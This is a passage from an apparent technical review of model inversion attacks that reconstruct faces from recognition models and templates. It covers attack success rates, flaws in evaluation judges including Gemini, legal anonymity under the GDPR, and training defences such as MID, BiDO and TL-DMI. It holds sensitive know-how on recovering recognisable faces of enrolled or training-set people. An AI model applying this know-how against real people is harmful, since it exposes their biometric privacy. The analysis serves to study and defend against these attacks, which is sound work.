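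All three studies attacked ArcFace and also tested the results on FaceNet, which played no part in the attack. ArcFace and FaceNet are both published recognition networks. The photographs come from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 5,749 people, and each test compares a reconstruction with a different photograph of the target from the one that produced the template:

| Attack | Measure | ArcFace (attacked) | FaceNet (not attacked) |
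|---|---|---|---|
| DarkerBB | accuracy on pairs | 99.8% | 92.2% |
| LBFTI | match rate at 1% false accepts | 98.6% | 86.9% |
| LBFTI | match rate at 0.1% false accepts | 95.1% | 59.5% |
| DiffMI | match rate at the equal-error threshold | 99.6% | 91.0% |

The equal-error threshold is where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. The measures differ, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks. DarkerBB's figures are the most favorable to the attack, because half the pairs show two different people, and correct decisions about those pairs also count toward accuracy. If all of FaceNet's errors were on reconstructions, it would have rejected nearly 16% of the reconstructions. The test's threshold was also chosen to suit pairs that included reconstructions, whereas a real system's would be set using photographs.

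The FaceNet column is the stronger evidence of a likeness. An attack that maximises similarity on ArcFace can succeed by exploiting features specific to that network, but a match on FaceNet has to come from something both networks respond to. The FaceNet score also indicates whether the face would match on other recognition systems. During DarkerBB's search, similarity on ArcFace kept rising up to 45,000 steps, while similarity on FaceNet levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 and then tended to fall.

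DiffMI's results for four attacked systems show how little the first column can reveal. Wang and colleagues report averages that include the attacked system, so the last column here recalculates them without it:

| Attacked system | Match rate on that system | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 98.6% | 66.5% |
| PartialFace | 98.8% | 79.6% |
| DCTDP | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| ArcFace | 99.6% | 93.1% |

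On the attacked system, the reconstructions matched about as often as real photographs did. The four systems differ clearly only in the last column. PartialFace and DCTDP were designed to resist inversion, yet reconstructions from their templates transferred better than those from the older FaceNet. Each average covers a different set of three systems, so small differences between the averages mean little.

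A system that was not used in the attack can still resemble the attacked one. ElasticFace, which has the same architecture as the ArcFace network in the LBFTI tests, matched 94.1% of LBFTI's reconstructions at a false accept rate of 0.1%, while FaceNet matched 59.5%. Part of that gap may come from photographs that FaceNet would have failed to match anyway, but Shen and colleagues give no match rates for real photographs. The missing baseline matters even more on AgeDB, which shows people at widely different ages. LBFTI's match rate there was 33.0% on ArcFace and 14.3% on FaceNet, and nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to ageing. A false accept rate of 0.1% is also ten times the loosest rate that George and colleagues describe for deployments, so match rates in practice would probably be lower.

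People also recognised many of the faces. In a survey by Shen and colleagues, 156 respondents picked the original photograph out of four 92% of the time, though the wrong options were chosen at random, as in the 2015 line-up. Wang and colleagues made the task harder by using similar-looking people as the wrong options, and their ten participants still picked the right person out of three about 81% of the time.

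### What carries over from closed-set classifiers

As with classifiers, attacks on face recognition systems can overfit to the attacked model, so the resulting images need to be evaluated with a separate model. A good image prior helps in attacks on both kinds of system, and hiding the weights does not stop either attack. A high similarity score also does not prove that an image looks like the target. CLIP, for example, has matched noise-like images to text descriptions.

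Attack accuracies reported for classifiers do not carry over to face recognition systems that compare embeddings, because they measure how often an evaluation classifier ranks the right person first on a fixed list, with no threshold and no strangers to reject. A defence that causes false certainty about strangers' faces would also do more harm in an open-set system, which routinely processes such faces. Training methods that limit what a classifier memorises protect the people in its training data, but an enrolled user's template is computed after training, from that user's own photograph.

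Templates therefore need protection too, for example by transforming each one before storing it. Han and colleagues trained FEM on templates protected in three ways and tested the reconstructions with ArcFace as an outside model. ArcFace accepted 76.9% of the reconstructions from unprotected templates. It accepted 15.4% with either PolyProtect or SlerpFace, but another model, MobileFace, still accepted 50% and 79% respectively. MLP-Hash hardly helped, since ArcFace still accepted 71.6%. However, the researchers used the same random transformation for everyone, although MLP-Hash is meant to use a different one for each user.

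### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. If a trained model still contains personal data, its operator may need a legal basis to use it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities have to assess each case.

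A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the operator or anyone else. Authorities may expect stronger resistance from a public model than from one that only employees can access.

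The opinion cites the 2015 face study and *The Secret Revealer*, and lists model inversion among the attacks to test against. It adds that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Similarly, George and colleagues say that failed inversions in their audit of general image encoders don't prove privacy, because the results depend on the generator and the effort spent.

An undefended face classifier with public weights would have trouble meeting this standard, since an attacker needs only a ready-made generator and a few minutes per person. Showing that the reconstructions are imperfect isn't enough to meet it either, because according to the opinion, personal data inferred from a model may be inaccurate. Templates are a simpler case, because a template stored under a user's account relates to an identified person whether or not anyone can invert it.

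Whether data counts as personal in law has since come to depend more on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). The EDPB adopted this approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for consultation in July 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace guidance from 2014, on which the 2024 opinion partly relies.

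Under this approach, a template without a name might be anonymous for a contractor who can't link it to a user. That argument is weaker if the contractor can also query the embedding network, because inverting the template may then produce a recognisable face. The Digital Omnibus, a package of reforms that was still a proposal in November 2026, may also change the GDPR. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) discussed its likely effects that month.

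## Whether the reconstructions show the right person

Researchers measure attack accuracy with an evaluation classifier trained on the same task and the same private photographs as the classifier under attack. Ho and colleagues argue that the evaluation classifier therefore counts many reconstructions as successful when they don't show the intended person. When they evaluated the images with a different kind of model, the success rate of one Plug and Play Attack fell from 91% to 28%.

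### Mistakes that two classifiers share

The classifiers usually used to evaluate reconstructions are very accurate on photographs. Peng and colleagues report test accuracies of 96.5% on FaceScrub and 94.9% on CelebA for the Inception-v3 networks they use to evaluate their high-resolution attacks. That accuracy may not carry over to reconstructions, because an attack optimises its images to raise the target classifier's score, and the same changes may also raise the evaluation classifier's score.

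This can happen in at least two ways. Both classifiers may have learned to recognise someone by a single feature, such as the white beard in the earlier example, and so accept any stranger who has it. Both can also pick up non-robust features from the photographs they share. Choosing a judge that differs from the target, as Zhang and colleagues required, removes some shared quirks, but not those that come from the photographs or the task.

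### Type I adversarial examples

Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes that people hardly notice but that alter the classifier's answer. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, call these Type II and define the opposite case. In a Type I adversarial example, the image changes so much that people see something else, but the classifier's answer stays the same. If f is the classifier's answer and h is a person's, then

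f(x′) = f(x), but h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Tang and colleagues attribute this to features that people use and the classifier ignores. Suppose every object has three measurements, and people sort objects by the first two. A classifier might sort the training examples perfectly using only the first and third. Changing the second measurement can then change which category people put an object in without changing the classifier's output.

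They also tried this on FaceNet. Starting from 1,000 CelebA photographs, they used a generator to change each person's apparent gender while keeping FaceNet's embedding close to the original. Thirty people checked the results. On average, 69.8% of the attempts succeeded, meaning that FaceNet still matched the two faces, people saw a different gender, and the new image still looked like a face.

A wrongly accepted reconstruction meets the same definition. Let x be a private photograph of the target person and x′ the reconstruction. The target classifier gives both images the same name, but a human viewer sees two different people. Ho and colleagues call the two cases mathematically equivalent. The definition covers only the answers that the classifier and the viewer give, so it fits any such mistake, whether the cause is a beard or an invisible pattern. An experiment is still needed to establish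 whether a second classifier will make the same mistake.

### Wrong faces compared with photographs of strangers

For that experiment, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not show the target person and ran them through evaluation classifiers. As a control, they took the same number of FFHQ photographs, assigned each a random identity from the private data, and counted how often the classifiers predicted that identity.

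| Attack | Judge | Wrong reconstructions accepted | Strangers' photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play, ResNet-18, FaceScrub | Inception-v3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| Plug and Play, ResNet-18, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The wrong reconstructions clearly carry over from one classifier to another. Ho and colleagues conclude that many of them contain Type I adversarial features, but the control, which uses strangers, is too weak to establish the cause. The low rates for strangers are close to chance, which is about 0.2% on FaceScrub, but a wrong reconstruction may share the target's hair, skin tone and face shape. A judge that must pick someone from a list could then pick the target because nobody else on the list is closer.

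A stricter control would use photographs of strangers that the target classifier confidently labels as the target person. If the judge also labelled most of those photographs as that person, ordinary resemblance could explain the result without any optimised pattern.

The experiment also depends on how wrong reconstructions are identified. Ho and colleagues apparently used the multimodal model they propose as a new judge, because the rates in most of their additional tests are identical to those from their re-judging.

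### Judging the reconstructions again

The new judge is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google that accepts both images and text. It receives each reconstruction with four randomly chosen private photographs of the target person, and answers yes or no to whether they show the same person. Its instructions are to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses. Gemini was not trained to sort the private photographs into classes, so it should share fewer of the target classifier's mistakes. It is also cheap, at about $21 for 71,880 images, while participants in the 2015 human line-up received at least 8 cents per answer.

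Ho and colleagues re-judged images from 27 combinations of attack, target and public data, four of which used defended models. The table shows a selection. The last column gives the percentage of the images Gemini rejected that the usual judge had accepted.

| Attack | Target and private data | Generator trained on | Usual judge | Gemini | Rejected by Gemini, accepted by usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
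| Plug and Play | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
| Plug and Play | MaxViT, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 79.48% | 30.19% | 77.16% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% | 94.60% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16, CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% |
| LOMMA | VGG16, CelebA | CelebA | 90.13% | 79.93% | 90.70% |
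| KEDMI | VGG16, CelebA | CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% | 69.80% |
| KEDMI | VGG16, CelebA | FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% | 41.33% |

The first row shows how the two verdicts combine. Out of 1,000 reconstructions, Gemini accepts about 284 and rejects 716. The usual judge accepts 94.6% of the first group and 90.1% of the second:

0.284 × 0.946 + 0.716 × 0.901 ≈ 0.91

That is about 268 right faces and 645 wrong ones, so if Gemini is correct, seven in ten accepted images show somebody else. An image the usual judge accepts has a 29% chance of being right, compared with 28% for any image from this attack, so the judge's acceptance adds almost no information.

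The same problem can occur even when the totals are similar. In the last row, the two judges' totals differ by only 4 points, but the usual judge accepted 44% of the faces Gemini accepted and 41% of those Gemini rejected. The judges disagreed on nearly half of the images, and the totals are close because the errors in the two directions mostly cancelled out.

The ranking of some attacks also depends on the judge. PLG-MI scored 9 points higher than LOMMA with the usual judge but 6 points lower with Gemini. This is probably because PLG-MI uses the target classifier both to train its generator and to guide its search, which gives it more chances to fit the target's quirks, while LOMMA uses auxiliary networks to avoid fitting them. BREP-MI uses only labels, but with Gemini it scored 72.9% against a VGG16 trained on CelebA, almost the same as PLG-MI, which has full access to the weights. With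 the usual judge, the two were 18 points apart.

The gap is smaller outside face recognition. For a dog-breed classifier, the rate fell from 82% to 75%, perhaps because an image only has to show the right breed, not a particular dog.

Ho and colleagues write that the success rate never reached 80% in any set-up, but in their own repeats LOMMA on VGG16 averaged 80.7% over three runs. These rates are percentages of images rather than people. The Plug and Play Attack normally keeps 50 faces per person, so a rate of 28% could mean several good likenesses for one person and none for another. The leak is therefore substantial even at the corrected rates, although the attacker would have trouble telling which faces are accurate.

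### How reliable the multimodal judge is

Ho and colleagues first tested candidate judges on real photographs. Half of the tests showed the same person, and half showed different people. On FaceScrub, Gemini accepted 93.84% of the matching sets and 4.41% of the others. The paper also reports that Gemini wrongly rejected 3.16% of the matching sets. Since there were no refusals, this figure and the 93.84% should add up to 100%, so one of them must be an error. On CelebA, Gemini accepted 94.88% of the matching sets and 8.25% of the others. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, made somewhat more mistakes.

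ChatGPT-5 refused to answer in more than three quarters of cases. When the researchers removed the wording about identity, refusals fell below 2% and it did about as well as Gemini, but they don't report its judgments of reconstructions. Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.08% of the images in the first row of the table, close to Gemini 2.0's 28.37%, but the two models come from the same family and may make the same mistakes. Rewording the question changed the result by about 3 points.

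Reconstructions are harder to judge than these photographs because a wrong reconstruction usually shares traits such as age, sex and skin colour with the target, while two people picked at random often differ in them. To test Gemini on reconstructions, Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 images and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the faces people had accepted, but also 22.88% of those they had rejected, which is five times its error rate on FaceScrub photographs.

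So Gemini's figures may be too high. If those two rates applied to the Plug and Play Attack on ResNet-18, only about 8% of its images would show the right person, since

0.08 × 0.952 + 0.92 × 0.229 ≈ 0.29

They can't apply everywhere, because Gemini accepted only 1.56% of the IF-GMI images made with MetFaces, far below 22.88%. The calculation only illustrates how much the result depends on the judge's errors.

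In another comparison with human verdicts, Gemini wrongly accepted 15.13% of the faces and the usual judge 43.70%. This supports the main claim that the usual judge accepts far too many. But 43.70% is well below most of the error rates in the re-judging, which treat Gemini's answers as the truth. The mix of attacks may differ, so the human verdicts are better evidence that the usual judge accepts too many faces than of how many it wrongly accepts.

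Other research also suggests that multimodal models can be too lenient. *Towards Zero-Shot Differential Morphing Attack Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on morphs, which blend the faces of two people, and found a considerable risk that they accept a morph as genuine. The risk was greater for Gemini than for ChatGPT-4o. A reconstruction can similarly mix features of the target with features from the generator.

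### Whether it rejects degraded but correct faces

The opposite error, rejecting a face that people would accept, is harder to rule out. Gemini rejected only 4.84% of the faces people had accepted, but that figure excludes the 85 images on which people disagreed, which probably include many of the blurred or distorted likenesses.

Multimodal models do have trouble with poor images. *FaceXBench* (2025), a benchmark for face-related tasks, found that the best models answered about 70% of its face recognition questions correctly and did much worse at low resolution. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2026), they also do worse than specialised systems at matching a photograph with an infrared image. But Gemini accepted the most reconstructions from attacks at 64 by 64 pixels, so low resolution alone evidently doesn't make it reject them.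 A wrong face may even be harder to rule out when less detail is visible.

The MetFaces result is more doubtful. Its generator was trained on works of art, so even a good likeness may look painted, and the instructions to Gemini don't mention artistic style. In the original IF-GMI experiments, the method's MetFaces reconstructions were closer to the private photographs than those of the Plug and Play Attack, as measured by FaceNet. Having people judge these images separately would show whether Gemini rejected them for showing the wrong person or for looking painted.

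Gemini's errors may also depend on the target's demographic group. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two photographs showed the same person. It was right 90.0% of the time overall, but 80.1% for Asian women and 94.5% for both Black women and white men. Differences in measured leakage between groups could therefore partly reflect differences in Gemini's accuracy.

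An open model isn't yet a good substitute. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) found that the best open model was 93.3% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild and 66.0% on photographs taken 30 years apart, while a specialised network reached 99.8% and 98.3%. More photographs per person may help. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) measured an equal error rate of 8.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B on a collection with about 20 images per person and 34.4% on one with fewer than four, though the collections differ in other ways too. In Ho and colleagues' tests, using between two and five reference photographs hardly changed Gemini's result.

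### When the usual judge accepts too few

The usual judge can also underestimate leakage. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, attacked models that look at a photograph and answer with the person's name. They used four measures on reconstructions of people from FaceScrub (for FaceNet distance, lower means more alike):

| Target model | Usual judge | Multimodal judge | People | FaceNet distance |
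|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 37.6% | 61.0% | 56.9% | 0.73 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 25.1% | 55.1% | 53.4% | 0.92 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 14.6% | 47.9% | 57.2% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.2% | 32.0% | 54.5% | 1.13 |

Here the usual judge accepted far fewer images than people did. This fits the idea that wrong acceptances come largely from the judge and target sharing a design, because these targets produce words instead of scores for a fixed list of people. However, the multimodal judge resembles these targets more than the usual judge does, so it may make the same mistakes they do.

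The human figures are less informative than they look because they stay between 53% and 57% while every other measure varies widely, and random clicking would give 50% if the workers simply answered yes or no. The usual judge's errors can also depend on how it was trained. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), an adversarially trained version accepted 90.1% of one set of reconstructions, while the ordinary version accepted 43.0% of the same set.

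### Feature distance, FID and the Knowledge Extraction Score

**Feature distance** measures how much the features a network computes from the reconstruction differ from those it computes from real photographs of the target. Fang and colleagues describe a common version that uses only the nearest photograph. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, feature distance can show a partial likeness.

How much a distance shows depends on which network computes it. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024) reports one distance from the evaluation classifier and another from FaceNet. The first relies on the same features as the usual test, which is whether the evaluation classifier labels the reconstruction as the target, so it offers little independent evidence. FaceNet is a better check because the search doesn't use it. But Tang and colleagues showed that a search aimed at FaceNet can fool it too, and an average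 distance doesn't show how many faces would pass as the target.

**FID** can show whether a set of reconstructions is realistic and varied, but not whom the images show. Shuffling the names attached to the images would leave the score unchanged. Chen and colleagues calculate FID only for reconstructions that the evaluation classifier accepts, because they want to measure detail beyond what recognition requires. The classifier's mistakes therefore also affect which images are included in the calculation.

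**The Knowledge Extraction Score** is the accuracy of a new classifier, trained only on the reconstructions, when tested on the target's real training photographs (*Rank Matters*, 2024). It doesn't require a judge to assess each image, and it should be near chance if the reconstructions contain no information about the private people. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) uses a similar score as one of four measures of risk.

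A high score shows that the reconstructions contain information that separates the people in the private data, but not that anyone could recognise those people from the reconstructions. If every reconstruction of one man shows a different stranger with his white beard, the new classifier can learn the beard and then identify his real photographs. DAFL is a more extreme case, because its student network learned to classify real photographs by training on unrecognisable images.

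## Defences that limit what the classifier learns about its inputs

Fang and colleagues distinguish defences that alter a model's output, such as rounding or hiding the scores, from defences that change its training so that the weights reveal less. MID, BiDO, TL-DMI and MIDRE all change the training. Their rationale is that attacks exploit the link between images and the classifier's responses, so a classifier that depends less on its inputs should leak less. Yang and colleagues make the related claim that complex networks are especially vulnerable because they are more likely to memorise their inputs. In July 2026, Torp and colleagues published experiments that contradict much of this.

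The attack accuracies below come from the usual evaluation classifiers, so they are better for comparing defences than for counting recovered people.

### MID: a penalty on mutual information

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, proposed MID, which trains a classifier to minimise

classification loss + λ · I(X; Ŷ)

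X is the input image, Ŷ is the classifier's output and λ sets the weight of the penalty. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the image:

I(X; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | X)

H(Ŷ) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen the image, and H(Ŷ | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a classifier always correctly names which of 1,000 equally common people is in an image, the uncertainty falls from log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, to zero, so the mutual information is about 10 bits. A classifier that ignored the image would reduce the mutual information to zero but would be useless. At best, then, the penalty removes the information that the classifier doesn't need to name people.

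Mutual information is very hard to compute for images, so MID limits it indirectly. It adds a layer that computes a mean and a variance for each feature, uses them to sample random features Z, and passes on only Z. The output Ŷ can't contain more information about the image X than Z does, so penalising an estimate of I(X; Z) also limits I(X; Ŷ). The noise blurs small differences between images, and the network has to use what remains to tell people apart.

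The penalty works against the classification loss, which rewards a strong link between images and outputs. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this conflict in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, using a related measure of dependence. Raising the penalty's weight from 5 to 20 reduced a face classifier's accuracy from about 85% to 0.15%.

### BiDO: a penalty on the layers in between

To avoid this conflict, Peng and colleagues apply their penalty to the network's intermediate layers and add a reward for information about the label. Their method, BiDO, minimises

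classification loss + λ_x Σ d(X, Z_j) − λ_y Σ d(Z_j, Y)

Z_j stands for the activations of layer j, Y for the correct label and d for a measure of dependence. The version that protected faces best uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(X, Z) = ‖E[φ(X) ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ‖²

Here φ and ψ turn the images and the activations into long lists of nonlinear features, and E is the average. The expression inside the bars contains the covariances between every image feature and every activation feature, and HSIC is the sum of their squares. With suitable features, HSIC is zero only if X and Z are independent.

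In practice, BiDO estimates HSIC from a batch of N images as

Tr(K H L H) / (N − 1)²

The matrix K contains the similarity of each pair of images, L contains the similarity of their activations, and H subtracts the averages. The estimate is high when similar images produce similar activations and dissimilar images produce dissimilar ones. For only two images, it simplifies to (1 − a)(1 − b), where a is the similarity of the images and b is the similarity of their activations. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the estimate is 0.72. If the network gives both images identical activations, b is 1 and the estimate is 0.

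A network that gave every photograph the same activations would have the lowest possible HSIC but couldn't identify anyone, so BiDO also needs the reward for dependence on the label. When Peng and colleagues removed that reward, test accuracy fell to 0.83%.

They compared both defences on a CelebA classifier. The table shows two of the three settings they tried for each:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, KEDMI | Attack accuracy, GMI |
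|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.2% | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| MID, milder setting | 78.7% | 69.6% | 15.7% |
| MID, stronger setting | 68.4% | 54.7% | 12.4% |
| BiDO, milder setting | 80.4% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| BiDO, stronger setting | 70.3% | 31.0% | 3.1% |

BiDO clearly did better than MID here. At its milder setting it was more accurate than MID and harder to invert, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain why it leaked less. It still considerably increased the share of wrong answers on test photographs, from 13.8% to 19.7%.

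Another of their experiments raises doubts about why BiDO works. With the reward for dependence on the label but without the penalty on dependence on the image, KEDMI's attack accuracy was 27.5% and the classifier's test accuracy was 64.7%. Adding the penalty raised attack accuracy to 31.4% and test accuracy to 76.4%. The penalty was supposed to protect the images, but it restored test accuracy instead, and most of the protection was there without it.

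### TL-DMI: fewer layers trained on private photographs

Face classifiers often start from a network already trained on public images. Further training on the private photographs normally adjusts all its weights. TL-DMI, introduced in 2024, freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. Its inventors argue that fewer adjustable weights can hold less private information.

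Torp and colleagues tested TL-DMI, MID and BiDO on ResNet-152 classifiers, using the Plug and Play Attack:

| Training method | FaceScrub: test accuracy | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | CelebA: test accuracy | CelebA: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 80.2% | 47.4% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 36.2% |
| TL-DMI, six layers frozen | 91.1% | 19.0% | 68.8% | 8.0% |
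| TL-DMI, five layers frozen | not reported | not reported | 81.4% | 28.1% |

TL-DMI protected best on both datasets, but its results depend heavily on how many layers are frozen. On CelebA, unfreezing one more layer recovered most of the lost test accuracy but also more than tripled the attack accuracy.

Whether MID or BiDO is the stronger defence depends on the dataset and the network. On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, the attack reached 71.4% against MID and 53.0% against BiDO, whereas MID was the stronger defence on ResNet-152. Part of MID's good result on FaceScrub may come from tuning, since Torp and colleagues chose a lower learning rate for it there after finding that this made the defence stronger.

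### MIDRE: photographs with a piece missing

*Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* proposes MIDRE, a defence that changes only the training photographs and leaves the loss and network as usual. Each time training uses a photograph, MIDRE fills a randomly placed square with the average colour of ImageNet's photographs. The square covers at least 10% of the image, up to a maximum the defender chooses. After training, the classifier receives whole photographs.

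To study the effect of erasure, the researchers erased the same share of every training image within each experiment. In one high-resolution test, erasing 40% of each image lowered attack accuracy from 88.7% to 27.8% and raised test accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, erasing half of each image lowered attack accuracy by 69.4 points and raised test accuracy by 0.4 points. The trade-off was less favourable in two low-resolution tests, where erasing 20% lowered attack accuracy by 29.2 and 15.5 points and test accuracy by 2.8 and 3.9 points, respectively.

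The paper explains this by comparing features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. An attack produces images whose features match those of the training images. MIDRE trains on photographs with a square missing, whose features only partly overlap with those of whole photographs. The reconstructions' features therefore don't match those of the real faces, but real faces of different people remain distinct enough to classify.

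The geometry of the erased squares may add to this effect. A square that covers 40% of a square image has sides 63% as long, so it covers the centre wherever it is placed within the image. About 7% of the image, roughly around the nose in a centred face, therefore stays blank throughout training, or 17% if half the image is erased. The classifier never has to use this central area to tell people apart, so it may give the search little guidance there. If the size of the square varies, as in the full method, smaller squares sometimes leave the centre visible.

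MIDRE's inventors also put its success down to the smaller amount of private information that reaches the network. That is harder to reconcile with what Torp and colleagues found when they removed far more of each photograph. (BiDO and MIDRE may instead protect partly by creating false certainty, a possibility for the next section.)

### Differential privacy and people with many photographs

Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee, which none of these four defences has for reconstructed faces. A training procedure satisfies it if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one image and any set R of possible trained models,

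Pr[model trained on S is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[model trained on S′ is in R] + δ

The number δ is a small allowance for rare failures. If δ is zero, ε = 1 means that adding or removing one image changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, about 2.7.

A face classifier usually learns from many photographs of each person. If differential privacy limits the effect of removing one photograph to a factor of e^ε in the probability of any outcome, removing n photographs can change that probability by a factor of up to e^(nε). The usual CelebA selection has about 30 photographs per person, so at ε = 1 per image, removing one person entirely could change the probability by a factor of up to e³⁰, about ten trillion. This bound of ε = 30 for the person guarantees practically nothing. The bound would be looser still for FaceScrub, which has about 92 photographs per person. Under this rule,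 guaranteeing ε = 1 for a person with 30 photographs would require an ε of 1/30 per image, and so far more noise.

The guarantee also does little against inversion because it protects individual photographs. An inversion attack is meant to recover what a person's photographs have in common, which hardly changes when one of them is missing.

Wang and colleagues extend the argument to the whole training set. They imagine an attacker who has to tell whether a model learned from the real data or from data in which the private features have no connection to the labels. If the two datasets differ in all n entries, and δ is again left aside, the attacker is right with a probability of at most

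e^(nε) / (e^(nε) + 1)

The bound is 73% when nε is 1, and almost 100% when nε is 30. Wang and colleagues show that it is tight, and conclude that differential privacy can't stop inversion while keeping a useful model. This goes further than their proof, because a tight bound only means that the worst case can occur, and some differentially private classifiers may leak less. The theorem shows why the guarantee is uninformative here, but we need tests to find out what an attack recovers.

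Tests of differential privacy are also discouraging. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced GMI, trained classifiers with noisy gradients, the usual way to make a neural network differentially private. According to Peng and colleagues, the noise gave no protection in those tests when the classifiers were accurate enough to be useful, much as in the warfarin study. Wang and colleagues repeated the GMI attack on a differentially private classifier with 81.4% test accuracy, and the reconstructions kept many of the targets' facial features. Reconstructions from a MID classifier with 80.8% accuracy looked like different people. These reconstructions may overstate MID's protection, because MID later barely reduced the success of the stronger KEDMI attack at a similar test accuracy.

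### Privacy without lower dependence

If these defences worked by reducing dependence on the inputs, HSIC should be lower in the models that leak less. Torp and colleagues measured it at the four main blocks of each ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, using BiDO's own code:

| Training method | Attack accuracy | HSIC, block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
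| MID | 39.1% | 71.5 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| BiDO, low-HSIC variant | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |

TL-DMI cut attack accuracy by 69 points but left HSIC almost unchanged. BiDO raised HSIC slightly, although its loss penalises HSIC. The loss also rewards dependence on the label, usually with ten times the penalty's weight, and this reward may raise HSIC by more than the penalty lowers it.

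The researchers then found that removing the reward and weakening the penalty did lower HSIC, but the resulting model leaked slightly more than ordinary BiDO. The difference was larger on a ResNet-18, with 81.7% for the low-HSIC variant and 53.0% for ordinary BiDO, though ordinary BiDO was also 6 points less accurate there. The figures for the variants come from attacks on 75 of the 530 people.

The last row of the table also shows that HSIC is a poor measure of information. Block 4 computes its activations from those of block 3, so it can't contain anything about the image that block 3 has lost. Yet HSIC rises from 9.3 in block 3 to 71.8 in block 4. The low values in the earlier blocks therefore can't mean that the details of the face had been lost. The experiment shows that HSIC, as these defences estimate it, doesn't explain their success, but it doesn't rule out other measures of dependence.

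A more basic problem with the original idea is that HSIC and MID's mutual information both measure how much of an image survives as it passes through the network, whereas an attacker wants to know what the weights contain about people in the training set. A network with random weights could preserve much of every image it received and still contain no information about anyone.

### Memorised labels and missing pixels

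Torp and colleagues also tested memorisation directly. They shuffled the labels in FaceScrub, so that each name belonged to a random collection of photographs, and trained a ResNet-152 until it gave the assigned name for 99.6% of the photographs. On new photographs it was right 0.1% of the time. The network could only have memorised the assignments, yet the Plug and Play Attack failed on it. The average FaceNet distance between a reconstruction and the nearest training photograph in its class was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a normally trained network.

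The researchers conclude that leakage doesn't come from memorisation. However, the attack searches for a face that represents a class, and a class of random photographs has no common face to recover, so the attack was likely to fail however much the network had memorised. The test is still informative, because the distance would have been small if the attack had recovered any single photograph from the class. It shows that memorisation alone doesn't make this attack work, but a network that has memorised photographs might still be vulnerable to an attack designed to extract them one by one.

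In the opposite experiment, the researchers hid most of each photograph. They placed a layer in front of the network that multiplies every pixel by an adjustable weight, and trained it with a penalty that drove most of those weights to zero. They then deleted the pixels with zero weight from all the photographs and trained a new network on what was left. The table compares the result with ordinary training that stopped early, at a similar test accuracy:

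| Network and training | Pixels deleted | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, stopped early | 0% | 91.7% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152, pixels deleted | 97.8% | 91.0% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 0% | 89.0% | 62.0% |
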